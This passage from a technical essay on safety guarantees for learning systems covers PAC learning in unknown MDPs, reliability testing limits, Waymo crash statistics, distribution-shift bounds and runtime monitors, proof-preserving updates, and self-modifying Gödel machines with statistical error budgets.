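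Perez and colleagues define the recurrence time, T, using sets of states that the system cannot leave and within which it can get from any state to any other. For example, a robot might end up moving between two rooms forever. T is the number of steps after which, with probability at least 1 − ε, a run has visited every state in such a set twice. This number is for the slowest case among all controllers that always choose the same action in the same state. A run of T steps usually shows what the system will keep doing forever.

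With probability at least 1 − δ, the final controller's chance of meeting the specification is within 6ε of the best possible. The number of samples is polynomial in T, 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions. This polynomial bound is consistent with the theorem of Yang and colleagues because T depends on the transition probabilities and grows as the decisive transition becomes rarer.

Engineers who don't know T can calculate an upper limit from p_min:

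T ≤ 2|S| · ln(ε/2) / ln(1 − p_min^|S|)

Here |S| is the number of states. The exponent comes from the worst case, in which the system has to make |S| transitions in a row that each have probability p_min. With three states, p_min = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, the limit is about 18,000 steps, and lowering p_min to 0.01 raises it to about 18 million.

The limit can be extremely loose. In one experiment, a robot on a small grid had to keep visiting two places while avoiding a trap. The combined model had 12 states and a smallest transition probability of 0.2. Its recurrence time was 19 steps, but the formula gives a limit of about 22 billion. Even with the correct value of 19, the theory required about 71 million samples of each action in each state. The program took 40 minutes, and every controller that Perez and colleagues saw it produce was optimal, although with ε = 0.05 the theorem would have allowed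 a success probability 30 percentage points below the best.

### Certificates under a minimum probability

A known p_min also makes it possible to learn a certificate for a fixed controller. Akshay and colleagues estimate the transition probabilities from samples and let V be the average number of steps to the target in the estimated model. In that model, V falls by exactly 1 per step. Let B be the largest value of V, and η the sum of all the errors in the estimated probabilities. These errors can raise the expected next value of V by at most Bη, so in the real system V still falls by at least

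1 − Bη

per step on average. The certificate is therefore valid if η is below 1/B.

Engineers can use p_min to calculate in advance how small η has to be. It is enough that η < (p_min/2)^D/D, where D is the number of steps on the shortest path to the target from the state furthest away. For p_min = 0.1, the total error has to be below about 0.00004 if D = 3, and 16,000 times smaller if D = 6. Since the error of an estimated probability shrinks only with the square root of the number of samples, going from D = 3 to D = 6 takes about 256 million times as much data. Akshay and colleagues don't know whether this exponential growth is unavoidable.

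They tested how cautious the condition is on seven small environments:

| Environment | Largest value of V | Guaranteed fall per step | Smallest actual fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle, forward moves with probability about 0.01 | 200 | −2.33 | 0.50 |
| Cycle with one bottleneck of about 0.01 | 82.5 | −0.65 | 0.78 |
| Cycle, forward moves with probability about 0.1 | 20 | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| Network without cycles | 3.1 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
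| 3 × 3 grid | 5.0 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Chain of six states | 15.7 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| 100 states with one rare transition | 10,667 | −105.67 | 0.96 |

V was a valid certificate in all seven environments, but the condition was enough to prove this in only four. In the other three, rare transitions made V so large that the guaranteed decrease in V was negative.

Akshay and colleagues calculated the actual fall from the true probabilities, which engineers would not have for an unknown system. They also created each "true" environment by slightly changing the estimated one, rather than producing the estimate from samples. The experiment therefore shows that certificates can tolerate small errors in the probabilities, but not that a learner would have discovered the rare transitions.

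### Where a minimum probability could come from

Data cannot establish p_min, because a transition much rarer than p_min will usually be missing from the samples, just as an impossible one would be. p_min has to come from knowledge of how the system works. For example, if a program makes each random choice by drawing a single 16-bit number, every possible outcome has a probability of at least 1/65,536. Simulators and some communication protocols make random choices this way.

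The assumption is a strong one for a car, although Akshay and colleagues call it mild because it applies only to transitions that can actually happen. No law of physics sets a minimum for the chance that a tyre bursts or a child runs into the road in the next tenth of a second. Engineers could decide to ignore anything with a probability below one in a billion per decision. But if 100,000 cars each drive for an hour a day and make ten decisions a second, the fleet makes 3.6 billion decisions daily, and an event just below the limit would happen three or four times a day. A lower limit would be safer but would require far more data.

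Engineers sometimes know which transitions are possible without knowing their probabilities. A floor plan, for example, shows which rooms a robot can enter from the corridor. In the two MDPs of Yang and colleagues, this knowledge would be enough to choose the right action without any samples. In larger systems, the learner still has to estimate probabilities. It can collect data until its upper and lower bounds on the chance of success are within ε of each other. How long this takes depends on the unknown probabilities.

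Stopping as soon as the bounds are narrow enough can invalidate the statistics, as it does in tests of a frozen network. Kueffner and colleagues prove that with standard confidence intervals and a small enough error probability δ, there are cases where an endless series of checks is certain to produce a wrong interval. They found that most earlier methods for unknown MDPs allow the full δ at every check, which invalidates those methods' proofs. They instead use confidence sequences, which are wide enough that all the intervals are correct at once with the stated probability. On average, their best method used 1.3 times as many samples as the best method for each problem, compared with 50 times for the only earlier method they consider sound.

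They include the algorithm by Perez and colleagues among those with invalid proofs. The objection may not apply to that algorithm, because it estimates each action's probabilities from the action's first k trials and then leaves them unchanged.

### Guarantees in the limit

Palasamudram and colleagues guess p_min instead of requiring it to be known. Their algorithm learns in stages to reach a goal in an unknown MDP. In stage k, it sets its guess for p_min, as well as ε and δ, to 1/2^k. The guess is too high at first but eventually falls below the true value. If the true minimum is one in a million, this happens in stage 20. From then on, each stage has a valid PAC guarantee.

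The chances of failure in these later stages add up to a finite number, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail. ε also eventually becomes smaller than the difference between the best controller and the next best, so a near-optimal controller then has to be exactly optimal. With probability 1, the algorithm therefore reaches a stage after which it produces only optimal controllers.

Engineers cannot tell from the guarantee when they can stop, because the decisive stage depends on two unknowns, p_min and the difference between the two best controllers. Palasamudram and colleagues derive a worst-case limit for that difference. For an MDP with three states, two actions and probabilities that are multiples of 0.1, the limit is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸, which ε would not reach until stage 58.

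The algorithm did much better in practice. On nine standard benchmarks, the controllers stopped improving at stage 2 in the median case. In a benchmark about processes that share resources, however, the algorithm's bounds on the chance of success began to converge only around stage 16. The algorithm had found an optimal controller long before these bounds gave evidence that it was optimal. The researchers could recognise this earlier because they knew the right answer for each benchmark, but engineers working with an unknown system would have had to wait for the bounds.

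### How a proof reaches "never"

The proof for the braking car establishes "never" without a single test drive. It shows that the margin is positive at the start and that nothing the environment model allows can make it negative. Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems*, give a version of this argument for systems with random disturbances. For some fixed γ between 0 and 1, the barrier function h has to satisfy

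h(next state) ≥ γ · h(x)

for every safe state x and every possible disturbance. Since h is negative in every unsafe state, a system that starts in a safe state can never reach an unsafe one.

Engineers who have only samples cannot check a condition on every state and every disturbance, so Wu and colleagues offer a weaker guarantee. With confidence 1 − δ, for at least a share 1 − α₁ of the safe states, the system will stay safe for one more step with probability at least 1 − α₂. They propose applying this guarantee again at each step, but acknowledge that it does not make every run safe. Even a small risk per step adds up over a long run. The system might also spend much of its time in the states the guarantee leaves out, because α₁ limits their share of all safe states, not how often the system visits them. Wu and colleagues note that existing methods for longer periods usually need prior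 knowledge, such as a Lipschitz constant.

The braking proof is consistent with Yang and colleagues' theorem, which concerns learners that must handle every possible MDP. The engineers rule out almost all of these MDPs when they write the environment model. For example, the model assigns exactly zero probability to the brakes releasing by themselves. Test drives cannot establish that zero, for the same reason that they cannot establish p_min. The engineers have to justify the assumption from their knowledge of how the brakes work.

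## Do guarantees from testing hold in use?

"Never crash" can be tested if it is limited to a fixed period, such as an hour. If a car completes 299 one-hour drives without crashing, we can say with 95% confidence that it crashes on at most 1% of such drives. But one crash every hundred hours is far too many, and showing a much lower rate takes much more driving. The result also applies only to drives like those in the tests, and conditions in use are rarely quite the same.

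### How long it takes to show that failures are rare

Suppose that a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. Its chance of running for t hours without a failure is then e^(−λt). To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below λ, engineers need a failure-free test that a system with rate λ would pass at most 5% of the time:

e^(−λt) ≤ 0.05, which gives t ≥ 3.0/λ

Showing that a system fails no more than once in 1,000 hours on average takes 3,000 hours of testing without a failure, or about four months. The most commonly quoted requirement for civil airliners is less than one catastrophic failure in 10⁹ hours. Showing that a system meets it would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, do not consider the requirement excessive. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft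 that just met it would still have about a one-in-ten chance of such a failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

Testing many copies of a system at once saves time, but confirming a very low failure rate can still take too long. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system that is allowed to fail on only one ten-hour mission in a billion. At that rate, a single copy would run for 1.1 million years on average before it failed, and 10,000 copies running together would take 114 years to produce the first failure.

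Littlewood and Strigini explain that frequent faults appear first, so each later repair takes longer to reach and improves the program less. Some engineers hoped to measure how quickly repairs reduce the failure rate, and then extrapolate. Butler and Finelli tried this with a program that failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 repairs, but the 23rd fault would be so rare that finding it would take about 340,000 years. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

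Littlewood and Strigini also asked what an observer with no prior opinion of a system should expect after it has run for t₀ hours without failing. Their answer is

P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀/(t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without failure, the system has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure, but only about a 0.1% chance of running another million. Anyone who expects a million after testing for 1,000 must have been almost as confident before the test. That earlier confidence needs separate evidence, such as a proof or long experience with very similar systems.

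### What redundancy can save

Components that vote, like the three sensing subsystems of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, could greatly reduce the testing needed. If three programs each give a wrong answer with probability 10⁻⁶ and their failures are independent, the probability that at least two fail together is about 3 × 10⁻¹². Engineers could support the figure for each program with about 3 million error-free tests, whereas supporting the combined figure by testing the whole system would take a trillion.

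The saving depends on the versions failing independently, and experiments have contradicted that assumption. Butler and Finelli describe one by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who had 27 versions of a program written to the same specification and ran each on a million inputs. The versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, but different versions failed on the same inputs so often that Knight and Leveson rejected independence with 99% confidence.

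One reason versions of a program fail together more often than independence would predict is that some inputs are harder than others. Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, that each version independently fails on a tenth of those, and that no version fails on the rest. Each version then fails on 0.1% of all inputs. If failures were independent across all inputs, two versions would fail together on one input in a million. Instead, they fail together on 1% × 10% × 10% of inputs, or one in 10,000, which is 100 times as often. Littlewood and Strigini point out that this happens even if the programmers never influence each other. Camera networks have the same problem with fog or low sun.

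Sensors that use different physical principles should fail together less often, but they can still share a weakness. In the braking system that Vin and colleagues analysed, a motorcycle ahead in the rain could put both the radar and the laser outside their manufacturers' guarantees.

Tests cannot confirm that versions of a program fail independently when joint failures must be extremely rare. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, two versions would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they instead fail together once in 10 million hours, a test lasting 100 years would have a more than 90% chance of showing no joint failure. Engineers who then assumed independence would underestimate the joint failure rate by a factor of about 1,000.

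### The record of driverless cars

The usual standard for driverless cars is the human driver, who is much less reliable than an airliner. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, a US research institute, calculated how far such cars would have to drive to show that they meet it. American drivers were then involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no worse. Estimating its death rate to within 20% would require 8.8 billion miles, which GlobalSpec reports would take 100 cars 400 years of non-stop driving.

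Driverless taxis have since covered almost the smaller distance. Waymo's *Safety Impact* page reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, in five American urban areas. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, compares its crashes with those average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, made its own comparison in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a third comparison, which Waymo made with the reinsurer Swiss Re using insurance claims.

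| Evidence | Driverless miles | Outcome | Difference from human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, to June 2026 | 271.3 million | Crashes with a serious injury or death | 95% fewer |
| | | Crashes with any injury | 82% fewer |
| | | Crashes that injured a pedestrian | 93% fewer |
| IIHS, 2021–2024 | About 50 million | Crashes that people would usually report to the police | 68% fewer |
| | | Crashes with any injury | 81% fewer |
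| Insurance claims | 25.3 million | Claims for injury | 92% fewer |
| | | Claims for property damage | 88% fewer |

These results are strong evidence that Waymo's cars have injured fewer people per mile than human drivers would have in the same places. Waymo and IIHS both counted crashes from the reports that companies must file with the federal road-safety regulator, and IIHS used Waymo's mileage figures, so their results are not fully independent. But the insurance claims are a separate record of crashes and support the same conclusion, and the overall differences are much too large to be chance. In the most severe category, Waymo had about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo's count includes every crash involving one of its cars, whoever was at fault.

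The size of the advantage depends on the comparison. IIHS found 76% fewer reportable crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo found 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, but over a longer period and for a different kind of crash. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars drive nearly half their miles in California without a passenger. This may also reduce injuries, because an empty car has nobody inside to injure. It is unlikely to explain most of the difference, though, because crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle also fell, by 82%.

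Waymo's record is not yet enough to answer Kalra and Paddock's question about deaths. Waymo gives no separate figure for deaths and writes that its mileage is too small for a statistically significant result. Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles are enough only if nobody dies. After one death, the same calculation requires about 435 million miles.

The evidence falls much further short of the aviation standard. Driving 271 million miles at an average of 25 mph takes about 11 million hours. Even no failures in that time would support only a claim of less than one failure in 3.6 million hours, and the airliner requirement is almost 300 times as strict.

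The evidence is also limited. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways and covers cities with little snow, and analysts cited in Quartz (2026) observe that the cars drive only on roads mapped in advance. The 271 million miles combine many software releases, so no single release has driven that far. Other companies do not publish their driverless mileage, so IIHS could not calculate their crash rates.

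### When the conditions of use differ

Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that engineers could not measure a program's reliability in one environment and predict it in another. If engineers can limit how much the two environments differ, they can at least say how much worse the failure rate could become. The usual measure is the total variation distance, η, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two environments give to any event. "The car fails to stop in time" is such an event, so

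P(failure in use) ≤ P(failure in tests) + η

A 1% failure bound from testing therefore becomes 1% + η in use. Suppose that electric scooters appear on 2% of approaches in use but never appeared in the tests, and nothing else has changed. Then η is 0.02 and the bound is 3%. If the car never stops for scooters and fails on 1% of other approaches, its real failure rate is 2.98%, so engineers would need to know more to state a bound much below 3%.

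When engineers do know more, the bound can be far too cautious. The earlier car fails on 0.1% of dry approaches and 5% of wet ones, or 0.59% overall when a tenth are wet. When half are wet, η is 0.4 and the bound rises to 40.59%, but the real failure rate is only 2.55%. The bound is so much higher because it allows for the car failing on every additional wet approach.

A strict target also makes the guarantee more sensitive to shift. If engineers need a failure probability of 10⁻⁹, then η must be no more than 10⁻⁹, even for a system that never fails under test conditions. A kind of situation that the tests omitted would be too common if it occurred once in 100 million approaches. To rule it out by observation, engineers would need about 300 million approaches under the conditions of use, which is the original testing problem again.

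If engineers know how conditions have changed, they can reweight the test results instead of assuming the worst case. They multiply each result by the frequency of its conditions in use divided by their frequency in the tests. If wet roads go from 10% to 50% of approaches, each wet test counts 0.5/0.1 = 5 times, and each dry test counts 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 times. Dry roads then contribute 0.05% to the failure rate and wet roads 2.5%, for the correct total of 2.55%. Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues showed in 2019 that similar weights can extend conformal prediction to changed conditions.

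Weighting the tests makes the estimate less precise. If 100 of 1,000 tests were on wet roads, those 100 now account for half the total weight. By a standard formula, the weighted sample is about as informative as 360 tests from the new conditions.

To compare its taxis with human drivers, Waymo reweights human crash rates by how far its taxis drive in each part of a city. Crash rates vary by area, and the taxis' miles are distributed differently from those of other cars. Crash rates are also higher late at night, but Waymo cannot adjust for time of day because the mileage data for human drivers are annual averages.

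The method requires two conditions. First, the tests must include every situation that occurs in use, since reweighting results from dry roads cannot show how often the car fails on snow. Second, the failure rate within each situation must stay the same. If the wet roads in the tests had new asphalt and those in use are worn smooth, the car may fail on more than 5% of them, in which case the weighted figure will be too low.

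### Adjusting to errors as they happen

Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed a method in 2021 that needs no description of the shift. Adaptive conformal inference widens a bound after each error and slowly tightens it while there are none. Suppose that a camera system gives a range for the distance to an obstacle ten times a second, and the true distance should fall outside the range in 5% of frames. Let a be the share of misses that the system currently allows, starting at 0.05. After every frame it sets

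new a = a + γ(0.05 − miss)

where miss is 1 if the true distance was outside the range and 0 if it was inside. With γ = 0.01, a miss lowers a by 0.0095, and a frame without one raises it by 0.0005. A lower a means a wider range. Once a is zero or less, the range includes every possible distance, so the next frame cannot be a miss. This keeps a from ever falling below −0.01.

Adding up the changes over T frames gives

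number of misses = 0.05T + (first a − last a)/γ

The last term is at most (0.05 + 0.01)/0.01 = 6, so there are at most 506 misses in 10,000 frames, or about 17 minutes of driving. This limit holds for any sequence of conditions, including one an opponent chose to defeat the system.

The guarantee does not specify which frames will be misses, so any given frame could be one. The adjustments to a can even leave a car less prepared for a sudden change. If the system has no misses for 20 seconds on an easy road, a rises from 0.05 to 0.15 and the range becomes narrower. If the car then drives into heavy rain, it could misjudge the distance in 16 frames in a row before a drops below zero. At 20 m/s, it travels 32 m in that time. After that, the range includes every distance, so the car has to brake as if an obstacle were directly in front of it.

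The method also needs feedback after each frame on whether it was right. A car can often get this for a vehicle it is following, because later readings from closer range are more accurate. If the car never detects a pedestrian, it has no true distance to compare with, so it records no miss.

### Systems that choose what they see

Some distribution shift is external, such as a change in weather, but a self-driving car can also cause it through its own actions. For example, engineers might train a steering network on images from human drivers, who stay near the middle of the lane. A small steering error moves the car to one side, where the camera produces images that are rare in the training data. The network is then more likely to make another error, which moves the car further from the middle.

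Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed in 2010 how quickly such errors can accumulate. Let ε be the chance of a wrong action at each step while the system is in familiar situations. If errors never led to unfamiliar situations, a run of T steps would contain εT wrong actions on average. But the first error may lead to a situation unlike any in the network's training data, where it could choose wrongly at every remaining step, so the average can grow in proportion to εT². With ε = 0.001 and 50 steps, or five seconds of driving, the average could be as high as 1.3 wrong actions instead of 0.05.

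Researchers cannot learn this from an error rate on a fixed set of images, so they have to analyse the network together with the machine it controls. Corina Păsăreanu and colleagues did so in 2023 for an experimental system that keeps an aircraft on a taxiway. Its network estimates from a camera image how far the aircraft is from the centre line and which way it is pointing. They measured how often the network mistook each position for another on a representative set of images, and replaced the camera and network with these probabilities. This gave them a small probabilistic model, which they could use with a model checker to calculate the chance of the aircraft leaving the taxiway. They also calculated confidence intervals, since the probabilities came from a finite sample.

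A simplified example shows why the position matters. Suppose an aircraft is either near the centre of the taxiway or near its edge. An error at the centre takes it to the edge, an error at the edge takes it off the taxiway, and a correct reading returns it to the centre. If the network is wrong 2% of the time in both places, the aircraft's chance of leaving the taxiway within 100 steps is about 4%. Now suppose the network is still wrong 2% of the time at the centre but 30% of the time at the edge. If only 5% of the test images show the edge, the network's average error rises only to 3.4%, but the aircraft's chance of leaving the taxiway rises to 44%.

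This kind of analysis treats errors in successive images as independent once the position is known. If low sun causes the same mistake in ten images in a row, the risk may be much higher than the analysis estimates. The method accounts for distribution shift that the aircraft causes, but not for a change in the weather, because the test images have to represent the conditions of use.

Large pretrained models still have this problem. *LIBERO-Plus*, a 2025 study by Senyu Fei and colleagues, tested networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into the movements of a simulated robot arm. It varied seven things, including the camera's position, the arm's starting position, the lighting and the arrangement of objects. Modest changes reduced success rates from 95% to below 30%, and changes to the camera and the arm's starting position were among the most damaging. Rewording the instructions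 made little difference, but further tests suggested that this was because the models largely ignored them. Thousands more tests in the original scenes would have made the 95% figure more precise without revealing the drop. Newer models may well be more robust.

A driverless car also changes which dangers it meets, because other drivers react to it. Waymo's rate of injury crashes at intersections was 96% below the human benchmark, but its rate of rear-end injury crashes was only 48% below. Rear-end crashes make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes and a sixth of those in the benchmark. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) explains that a type of crash becomes a larger share of the total when its rate falls by less than the overall rate. Tests that copy the mix of human crashes would therefore give too little weight to the crashes that driverless cars still have.

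### Detecting a shift in time

A runtime monitor could warn engineers that the test conditions no longer apply. The simplest kind counts failures. Suppose the tests showed a failure rate of 1% and the monitor is meant to detect a rise to 5%. It starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by 5 after each failure, and multiplies it by 0.95/0.99 after each success. Each factor is the probability of that result at the 5% rate divided by its probability at the 1% rate. If the rate is still 1%, the average score stays at 1, and the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, by a theorem that Jean Ville proved in 1939. Engineers can therefore check the score after every result, and the 5% limit still holds.

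If the failure rate has risen to 5%, the score takes nearly 90 approaches on average to reach 20, and the car fails on four or five of them. That may be acceptable if a failure means stopping a little too close to a wall, but not if each failure injures someone.

Monitors can react sooner if they check the inputs instead. If the share of wet roads rises from 10% to 50%, the same method raises an alarm after about seven approaches, perhaps before any failure. But this works only if the engineers thought to measure wetness. A more general monitor compares each image with the training images and flags any that look unusual. Many unusual images are harmless. The monitor will also flag some normal images by mistake, and at 36,000 images an hour, an error rate of one in a thousand produces 36 false alarms an hour. A less sensitive monitor would raise fewer false alarms but miss more dangerous images.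 Neither kind of monitor can detect a change that leaves the images looking the same, such as black ice on a road that appears dry.

An alarm also has to leave enough time to act. Zheng and colleagues propose that a perception component report "unknown" when it cannot rely on its assumptions, and that a monitor then hand control to a simpler, verified controller. This works well for gradual changes, such as the arrival of autumn, because a fleet has time to slow down or stop operating. It also works for a sudden change if the car detects it far enough ahead. If the car on the wet road first detects that its brakes are weak 38 m from an obstacle, the verified controller can only reduce the speed of the collision.

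Across a fleet, a shift can be detected sooner when the failures are more common. Suppose a fleet drives 5 million miles a week and has Waymo's crash rates. If those rates doubled, a monitor of this kind would detect the change in injury crashes within about three weeks on average. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, it would take about three years. Regulators may not be able to detect changes even that quickly, because IIHS researchers had to sort the American crash reports by hand before they could compare them. IIHS president David Harkey said that current data collection is not good enough for continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion.

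## Does a guarantee survive further learning?

Most of the guarantees so far apply to a network that engineers froze before they checked it. If the network keeps learning, each update produces a system that nobody has checked. A shield avoids this problem because it checks the learner's actions, so the learner can change freely. But many systems have no shield, and a shield can't show whether an update has made the system better or worse.

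### Learning steps that preserve a proof

Gordon (2000), in *Asimovian Adaptive Agents*, asked which kinds of learning leave a proof intact. Each agent follows a plan with a finite number of stages. The plan lists the actions allowed in each stage and the stage that each action leads to. A planetary rover's stages might include collecting samples and delivering them to a lander. A model checker verifies the plan before the mission. During the mission, the agent changes its plan in small steps, such as removing an action or making it lead to a different stage.

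Removing an action preserves every specification written in LTL. A plan meets such a specification if every run that the plan allows meets it, and removing an action can only reduce the number of allowed runs. The lander can therefore delete "transmit" from its plan without a new check if its transmitter breaks. It must still make sure that some runs remain, because a plan that allows no runs satisfies every specification. Adding an action creates new runs, so it can break any specification.

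Whether redirecting an action can break a guarantee depends on the specification. One of Gordon's counterexamples, applied to the rover, concerns the rule "after every 'collect', eventually 'deliver'". In the original plan, collecting a sample moves the rover to a stage where it delivers. Learning then redirects "collect" so that the rover stays in its current stage, where it can collect samples forever without delivering any. The same change cannot break a rule that forbids an action, because every action in the new plan was already possible in the old one.

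| Change to the plan | "Never p" | "After every p, eventually q" |
|---|---|---|
| Remove an action or a transition | Preserved | Preserved |
| Redirect an action along an existing transition or back to the same stage | Preserved | May break |
| Redirect an action along a new transition | May break | May break |
| Add an action or a transition | May break | May break |

These results apply to a single plan. When several agents each adapt their own plan, only removals are safe without a check, because a redirected action can coincide with another agent's action in a way that was impossible before.

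For all other changes, the agent has to verify the plan again. Gordon's fastest method for rules of the "eventually" type works when learning adds an action to an existing transition, and it examines only that transition. For the rover, the method rejects the change if the new action is a "collect", or if the transition used to guarantee a "deliver" and the new action would let the rover skip it.

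Gordon tested this method on three agents with 45 stages each, which gives 91,125 combinations of stages. A full check took 48 minutes on average, while the fast method took six millionths of a second, almost half a billion times faster. The fast method never approves a change that breaks the rule, but half of its verdicts in this test were false alarms. The comparison also overstates its speed advantage, because the full check spent much of its time locating individual violations, which averaged more than 12,000 per plan. A more general incremental method, which can handle any of the changes in the table, was only 16% faster than the full check.

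### Reusing a proof after a network changes

Neural networks are harder to reverify because a training step usually changes most of the parameters slightly, so there is no single transition to examine. In *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023) contrast this with ordinary software, where most edits affect a small part of a large program. They reuse the structure of the old proof. Much of the work in branch and bound is finding good cases to split the problem into, and the old cases will probably still work if the parameters have changed only slightly.

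IVAN saves the list of cases from the original network's proof, drops the splits that helped little, and starts the new proof from what remains. In a worked example, it calculated bounds nine times for the original network and three times for the updated one. On average, IVAN made verification 2.4 times faster for image classifiers and 3.8 times faster for the ACAS Xu aircraft networks. It recalculates the new network's bounds for every case, so a poor list of cases can slow verification but cannot produce a false proof.

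These savings would help a company that releases an update every month, but they are far too small for a network that changes several times a second. Reuse also does not always save time. In *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026) studied a related method that shares parts of a proof between different questions about the same network. A shared part has to be general enough to cover many questions but precise enough to prove the property, and for some networks no such part exists. Sharing can then take longer than starting each proof from scratch. Their tool predicts when sharing will help, and was on average 1.13 times as fast as the previous method.

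### Certifying updates before they happen

*Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) calculates in advance which parameter values are acceptable and lets any training method choose among them. Suppose the braking car's controller has one adjustable parameter, w, and starts braking when the distance falls to w·v². With brakes that supply 5 m/s², the proof requires w to be at least 0.1. If w is currently 0.12, engineers could certify the range from 0.10 to 0.14. If training would lower w to 0.08, the program sets it to 0.10 instead, and the proof still applies.

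For a network, the certified region is a box with a range for each parameter. The method enlarges the box as long as it can show that every network inside it meets the requirement. It checks this using interval bound propagation on ranges of parameters instead of ranges of inputs. The bounds become looser with each layer, so the early layers of a deep network may be able to change very little. In tests with a pretrained image classifier, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues updated only the final layer after the first task.

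The requirement is usually an average accuracy on old tasks, so the guarantee is statistical. Suppose the method shows that every network in the box classifies at least 92% of 10,000 fresh examples correctly. A standard bound then gives an accuracy of at least about 90.8% on new examples from the same source, with 95% confidence.

*SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) applies the same idea to reinforcement learning. The method lists every state in which some action is dangerous, then certifies a box of parameters for which the controller chooses a safe action in every one of those states. In one test, a controller learned to cross a small frozen lake without falling into holes, and then had to learn a second map with the holes in different places. After ordinary retraining, the controller fell into a hole on the old map in nine out of ten training runs. A common method that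 discourages large changes to important parameters reduced this to four out of ten. When retraining was confined to the certified box, the controller never fell into a hole on the old map and still reached the goal on the new map every time.

The certificate covers only the old map, so it would not have prevented falls on the new one. The method used by Anisimov and colleagues also requires a finite list of states, which a lake of 16 squares has but a road does not.

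Sometimes the specification itself has to expand to cover a new obstacle, such as a large crate left in a warehouse aisle. In *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026) start with a controller that has a valid barrier function as its safety certificate, and draw a box around the new obstacle. The controller and certificate stay unchanged outside the box. Inside it, the method first tries to repair only the certificate, then adjusts the controller as well, and retrains both if that fails. Finally, it checks that the system cannot become unsafe by crossing the edge of the box in either direction.

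In four simulated environments with five new obstacles each, the method always restored the guarantee, usually within tens of seconds. Retraining everything from scratch failed in most cases, and took 17.3 times as long on average when it worked. The repaired controllers earned 16.2% less reward than the originals. Tens of seconds is quick enough for a warehouse robot that can stop and wait, but not for a car about to hit something. The proof also depends on a known environment model and a perception system that detects the obstacle.

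### Gödel machines: from proof to tests

A change can satisfy the specification and still make a system worse at its job. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is useful. It starts with an ordinary problem-solving program, a program that searches for proofs, and a set of axioms. The axioms describe the computer, the program's own code, what is known about the environment, and a measure of success called utility. The search continues until it finds a proof that making a particular change now would give higher expected utility than leaving the code as it is.

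If Schmidhuber's Gödel machine leaves its code as it is, it keeps searching for better changes, so a proof that justifies a change must also show that waiting for a better one would not be more useful. Schmidhuber concludes that every change the machine makes is globally optimal, given its axioms and resources. The machine can replace its proof searcher if it first proves that this would help.

However, the machine has to ignore every improvement it cannot prove useful. Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Schmidhuber thinks this should not worry anyone, because humans cannot do much without a proof either, but engineers adopt unproved changes all the time. For example, nobody can prove that a lower learning rate will make an image classifier more accurate on photographs taken next year, but a team can try it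 and measure the result.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, an AI coding agent that Jenny Zhang and colleagues presented in 2025, rewrites its own code and replaces the proof with such measurements. A program tests each new version on programming tasks and keeps the working versions as starting points for further changes. Over many rounds, the agent's score on a benchmark of real software problems rose from 20% to 50%. This shows that the later versions are much better on these tasks, but a small difference between two versions could be luck.

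### An error budget for updates

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) describes a way to limit how often a self-modifying system adopts a change that only looks better by chance. The system first gives each proposed change a quick screening test. If the change looks promising, the system freezes it and compares it with the current version on fresh data. It adopts the change only if this second test gives strong enough evidence of an improvement.

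A fixed error rate for each test would not be enough. If every test has a 5% chance of passing a useless change, the chance of adopting at least one in 100 independent tests is 99.4%. Wu and colleagues instead set a total error budget δ for the system's whole life and divide it among the tests. Test k may pass a change that is no improvement with probability at most

α_k = δ/[k(k+1)]

These amounts add up to δ, because 1/[k(k+1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k+1), and all the intermediate terms cancel. With δ = 0.05, the first test may use 0.025, the tenth about 0.00045 and the hundredth about 0.000005. By the union bound,

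P(the system ever adopts a change that is no improvement) ≤ δ

The theorem holds for any number of tests and any method of proposing changes, even if each proposal depends on all earlier results. It requires each test to keep to its error limit given everything that happened before it. If the system always uses the same measure of success, its true score never falls, with probability at least 1 − δ.

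Evidence for a small improvement can be expensive. Suppose both versions attempt the same tasks, each scoring between 0 and 1, and the new version's average is higher by μ. To pass with probability at least 1 − β, it is enough to use slightly more than

n = (2/μ²) · (√ln(1/α_k) + √ln(1/β))²

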